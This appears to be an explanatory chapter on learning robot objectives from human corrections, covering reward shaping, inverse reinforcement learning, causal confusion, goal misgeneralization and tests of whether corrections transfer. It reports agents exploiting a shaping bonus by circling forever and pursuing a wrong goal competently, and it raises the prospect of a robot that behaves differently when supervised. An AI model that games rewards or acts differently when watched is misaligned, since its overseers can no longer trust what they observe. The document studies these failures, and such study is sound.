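Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to change a reward function without changing which policy is best. First, give every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential. Then, each time the robot moves from s to a new state s′, add this bonus to its reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

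As before, γ is the discount factor. This technique, potential-based shaping, works because the intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses along a route are added up. If γ is 1, the total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Suppose Φ is minus the mug's height in centimetres. The robot gains a point for every centimetre it lowers the mug and loses a point for every centimetre it raises the mug. Every route from a 180-centimetre cabinet to a 70-centimetre table then earns 110 points, so the bonus can't make one route better than another.

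Bonuses that don't cancel can change behaviour completely. In an example from Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a bicycle loses 1 point for every step and gets 3 points for each step towards its goal. It gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it can earn more by circling forever than by arriving. With a potential-based bonus, it loses 3 more points on the step back, for a net loss of 2. Klassen also quotes a 1998 case in which a learning system was rewarded for cycling towards a goal but not penalised for cycling away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

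Shaping is harmless as long as the bonus depends on where the robot goes. But a method that learns from behaviour may make the bonus depend on the robot's commands instead, and the same command can have a different result in another room. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward can fail for this reason.

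For example, suppose an arm can swing left or right and then stays where it is. A tray on the left earns 1 point per time step, and γ is 0.9. Swinging left is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, and swinging right is worth 0. A second reward function gives 9 points for the command "left" and 0 for anything else. It is a shaped version of the first, with a potential of 10 at the tray and 0 elsewhere, so it leads to the same behaviour. If someone moves the tray to the right, an arm optimizing the first reward function swings right, but an arm optimizing the second still swings left.

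Fu and colleagues address this by learning a reward that depends only on the state. They prove that such a reward carries over to any dynamics (any rules for what each action does) if the true reward also depends only on the state and the training environment meets a mild condition. To test this, they learned a reward for running on a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on that reward crawled forward on the hind legs and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original body scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. However, a reward that depends only on the state can't capture preferences about the commands themselves, such as a dislike of high motor torque.

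### What a second environment adds

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour in one environment doesn't determine their reward function. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 unknown reward values. The probabilities of the 5 actions must add up to 1 in each state, so a policy gives only 80 independent values, which leaves 20 reward values free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing behaviour in a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can do the same.

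The proof assumes that people choose actions by the exponential model and that the learner knows their policy exactly. A few pushes are much weaker evidence than an exactly known policy, since each push rules out only the objectives under which it would have made the motion worse.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that imperfect knowledge of an expert's behaviour can make it hard to tell a reward from its opposite. Their example has one good state and one bad state. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25% of the time, and one action changes that figure very slightly. The two environments meet the mathematical condition for identifying the reward, but the expert's actions barely matter in either,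 so they fit a reward with the sign reversed almost as well. In a third environment, where one action keeps the agent in the good state and another leaves it, an agent following the reversed reward leaves the good state.

The robot equivalent would be correcting an arm in two kitchens where the furniture leaves only one possible route. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they differ. If the difference is large enough, the learned reward carries over to any dynamics. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment can carry over to small changes in it, so success in a slightly rearranged kitchen is weak evidence that the reward will work in a very different one.

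A learner that can choose its environments needs fewer of them to infer the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward as far as theoretically possible. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each environment by how much it should reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In tests with 100 random mazes, this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100.

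Villin and colleagues' method often chose mazes whose goals the expert couldn't reach. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. They also prove that extra demonstrations can't correct an error about something that none of the available environments reveals. For example, if the laptop and the table are always together, more pushes won't show which of them the person cares about.

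### The right action on the wrong cue

A copied policy can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

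More information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment in which one policy also received the car's recent path. An engineer who checked only prediction error would have chosen that policy because it predicted recorded driving better, but it had about 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 for the policy without the path.

Whether takeovers fix this confusion depends on what they record. Suppose the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and a person takes over and brakes for 20 time steps. The brake light is off at the first step and on for the other 19, so 19 of the 20 new examples support the wrong cue. In DAgger, the car keeps driving itself and the person labels what it should have done at each step. Because the car isn't braking, the light stays off and every "brake" label contradicts the cue. But the car has to keep driving towards the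 pedestrian while the software collects those labels.

De Haan and colleagues look for the right cues directly. They train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ask the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. On two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes with few questions. To do about as well, DAgger needed hundreds of questions on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On three Atari games, asking the expert didn't help, but trying out different subsets and comparing their total rewards did. This suggests that agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for a measure of success.

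Corrections make the confusion worse when they all come from the same setting. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot that learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. If the bowl stays there while a person gives 50 corrections, the policy gets 50 more examples in which the wrong cue works. Moving the bowl between corrections would favour a policy that looks for the cup itself.

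Other methods are designed to remove misleading cues without more corrections. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find confusing inputs and hide them from the policy. On two simulated control tasks, it performed nearly as well as a policy whose confusing inputs were hidden by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide what a policy attends to. Gaze could help with the bowl, but it can't show whether someone looking at a mug cares about its height or its tilt.

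An explicit, learned objective can also depend on the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which reward functions relied on the wrong features in three robot tasks, even after training on large numbers of human preferences.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A robot can also keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization. Falling into the first pit would instead have been a failure of capability.

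The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position did not. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. The kind of variety therefore matters more than the amount, and a few corrections in unusual layouts might be more useful than many in ordinary ones. But a few exceptions aren't always enough. In a maze where the reward was always near the upper right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region where the reward could appear was quite large.

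*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests why training on randomly varied environments can leave a robot with the wrong goal. Suppose one training kitchen in 100 separates the laptop from the table, and a robot with the wrong goal has a regret of 0.5 there and none elsewhere. Its average regret is only 0.005, so training for the best average score would do little to correct the goal. Training on the environments with the highest regret would concentrate on that kitchen. In the paper's grid-world experiments, training on random environments still produced wrong goals. Methods based on regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

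A supervisor who takes over when the robot goes wrong also directs training towards the robot's failures. This works only if the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour while someone is watching, and the person notices the difference. Otherwise the robot gets more practice at the wrong goal. A robot that learned to avoid interventions should therefore also be tested without a supervisor.

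### Testing in layouts that nobody corrected

An experimenter can use several layouts to test whether corrections changed a robot's objective or only its behaviour. They first measure the robot's regret in every layout. A person then corrects the robot in one layout until they are satisfied. Finally, the experimenter turns off learning and tests the robot in the other layouts without anyone touching it.

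Each new layout should change something different. Moving the table shows whether the robot learned about the table or about a place in the room. Adding a second table shows whether it learned about that one table or about tables in general. A third layout should separate features that varied together during the corrections. For example, if the laptop was on a high shelf, lowering the mug also moved it away from the laptop. With the laptop on the table instead, a robot that learned to keep the mug low will behave differently from one that learned to keep it away from laptops.

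The share of the improvement that carried over is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{fall in regret in the new layouts}}{\text{fall in regret in the corrected layout}}$$

The table gives invented results for three robots after the same corrections. All of them started with a regret of 0.40 in every layout.

| Layout | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected layout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
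| Table moved | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Second table added | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Laptop moved onto the table | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Average of the new layouts | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Transfer | 14% | 91% | 67% |

Regret fell by 0.35 in the corrected layout for all three robots, so a test there would not tell them apart. In the new layouts, robot A's average regret fell by only 0.05, or 14% of that gain, while robot B's fell by 0.32, or 91%. The correction therefore mostly patched robot A's behaviour rather than its objective. Robot C kept 67% of the gain on average, but it gained nothing in the one layout that separated the laptop from the table. It probably learned to avoid the laptop, which the average alone would not show.

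The experimenter should also include layouts where the robot already did well, because a wrong lesson about the laptop may raise regret there. It helps to record why the robot failed. A robot that drops the mug in a new kitchen may have the right goal but too little skill, while one that smoothly carries the mug high past a table has the skill but the wrong goal.

Measuring regret requires knowing what the person wants, which is easy in a laboratory where the experimenter assigns the preference. In someone's home, an experimenter could count the corrections that each new layout still needs, but that count can also fall because people are tired and stop correcting. Passing the test in three layouts doesn't identify the objective either, because other reward functions could produce the same behaviour in all three and different behaviour in a fourth.

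### Published tests of transfer

The user studies by Losey and colleagues tested only the tasks that people were correcting. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues came closer to the test described here when they tested taught features using 100 random routes, although an expert gave the corrections.

The most direct evidence about takeovers comes from Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*. A person takes over from a vision-language-action model, shows it what to do, and describes the problem in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A second model, which processes images and text, then writes a short program that turns the correction into a penalty:

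$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term might measure the mug's tilt, and the task term, weighted by λ, keeps the robot moving towards its goal. The penalty depends on the positions of relevant objects and their parts, so the software can recalculate it after someone rearranges the room.

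Before using the program, the software checks it against the recording. The penalty must be higher just before the takeover than during the person's correction, and it must pass a set threshold at least once before the takeover. If the program fails, the model revises it. The original policy never changes. During later tasks, it proposes several short movements whenever the penalty passes the threshold, and the software predicts the result of each and picks the one with the lowest penalty.

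Bahety and colleagues tested three simulated tasks, with five to eight corrections each, at three levels: the starting position where the person gave the correction, new object positions in the same scene, and new positions in unseen scenes. Fine-tuning on the takeovers, in the style of HG-DAgger, raised success by 40% at the first level but didn't generalize to the other two, so by the layout test it corrected only the behaviour. OopsieRecover did well at the first level and was significantly better than every alternative at the other two.

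On a real arm with three to six corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. It was significantly better than the alternatives at the first and third levels, but not significantly different from the uncorrected policy at the second. Each test had only 20 attempts.

In another experiment, OopsieRecover successfully placed a mug in 84% of 25 held-out arrangements after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28%. According to the paper's text, both methods used the same number of corrections, but a chart caption gives fine-tuning three times as many.

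The researchers also used a single correction to teach the robot to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. They then steered the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the software detected the problem and prevented the collision every time. Because they steered towards the handle in every trial, the experiment couldn't measure how often the software would interfere when nothing was wrong.

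These results are good evidence that a correction can transfer, but they don't show that a takeover alone contains enough information. The person also explained the problem and said which type of correction it was, information that fine-tuning couldn't use. In simulation, the software predicted movements with the simulator's own physics, an advantage that no real robot has. The method also assumes that people step in soon after the problem begins. If everyone waits until the mug is badly tilted, the threshold will be too high and the software will also act late.

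Kutasov and colleagues found a parallel in language models (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

### Whether a robot needs an explicit objective

An engineer can read an explicit objective, at least if it consists of named features or a short program. The robot can also use the objective to plan in a kitchen it has never seen, as robot B might have done.

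Reading the objective won't catch every mistake, because a weight on distance from laptops looks reasonable even when the person making the correction only cared about height. A wrong weight also affects the robot's behaviour in every kitchen where it is used, and a better planner can make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a robot's reward model is biased, a more accurate model of the world helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

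A policy that only copies people can also generalize if its training is varied enough. Villin and colleagues compared learned rewards with copied policies in 1,000 simulated environments that the learner had not seen. Each method learned from 100 expert demonstrations. The table shows regret, multiplied by 100, in the worst environment. In one set of training environments, the differences between environments were about even. In the other, some environments were nearly alike while others differed more.

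| What the robot learned | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward, from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Copied policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied policy, from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With one training environment, the learned reward did worse than the copied policy. In the evenly varied set, a policy trained to cope with different environments came close to the best learned rewards and did far better than a reward learned from one environment, so variety mattered more there than whether the robot had an explicit reward. In the unevenly varied set, the same kind of policy did no better than a reward learned from one environment, and choosing informative environments for reward learning helped a lot.

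The comparison favoured the learned rewards in one respect, because the software could compute a new policy for each test environment, while the copied policies had to work without adjustment. The environments were also small, with 20 states, and the expert gave full demonstrations instead of corrections. The results don't show how many takeovers a large robot policy would need in order to generalize as well.

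Much of an explicit objective's advantage comes from the features its designers choose. By listing features, they specify in advance that height may matter and wall colour does not, whereas a policy that works from camera images has to learn this from varied data. If the list is wrong or incomplete, correcting a policy may work better, provided that someone rearranges the kitchen between corrections to vary the data.

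OopsieRecover combines the two by keeping a general policy and adding small objectives, each with a gate that restricts it to certain situations. The gate limits the damage from a wrong penalty, but it can also keep a correct penalty from applying where it is needed. If the penalty for tilting a full mug applies only near the coffee machine, the robot may still tilt the mug on its way to the table.
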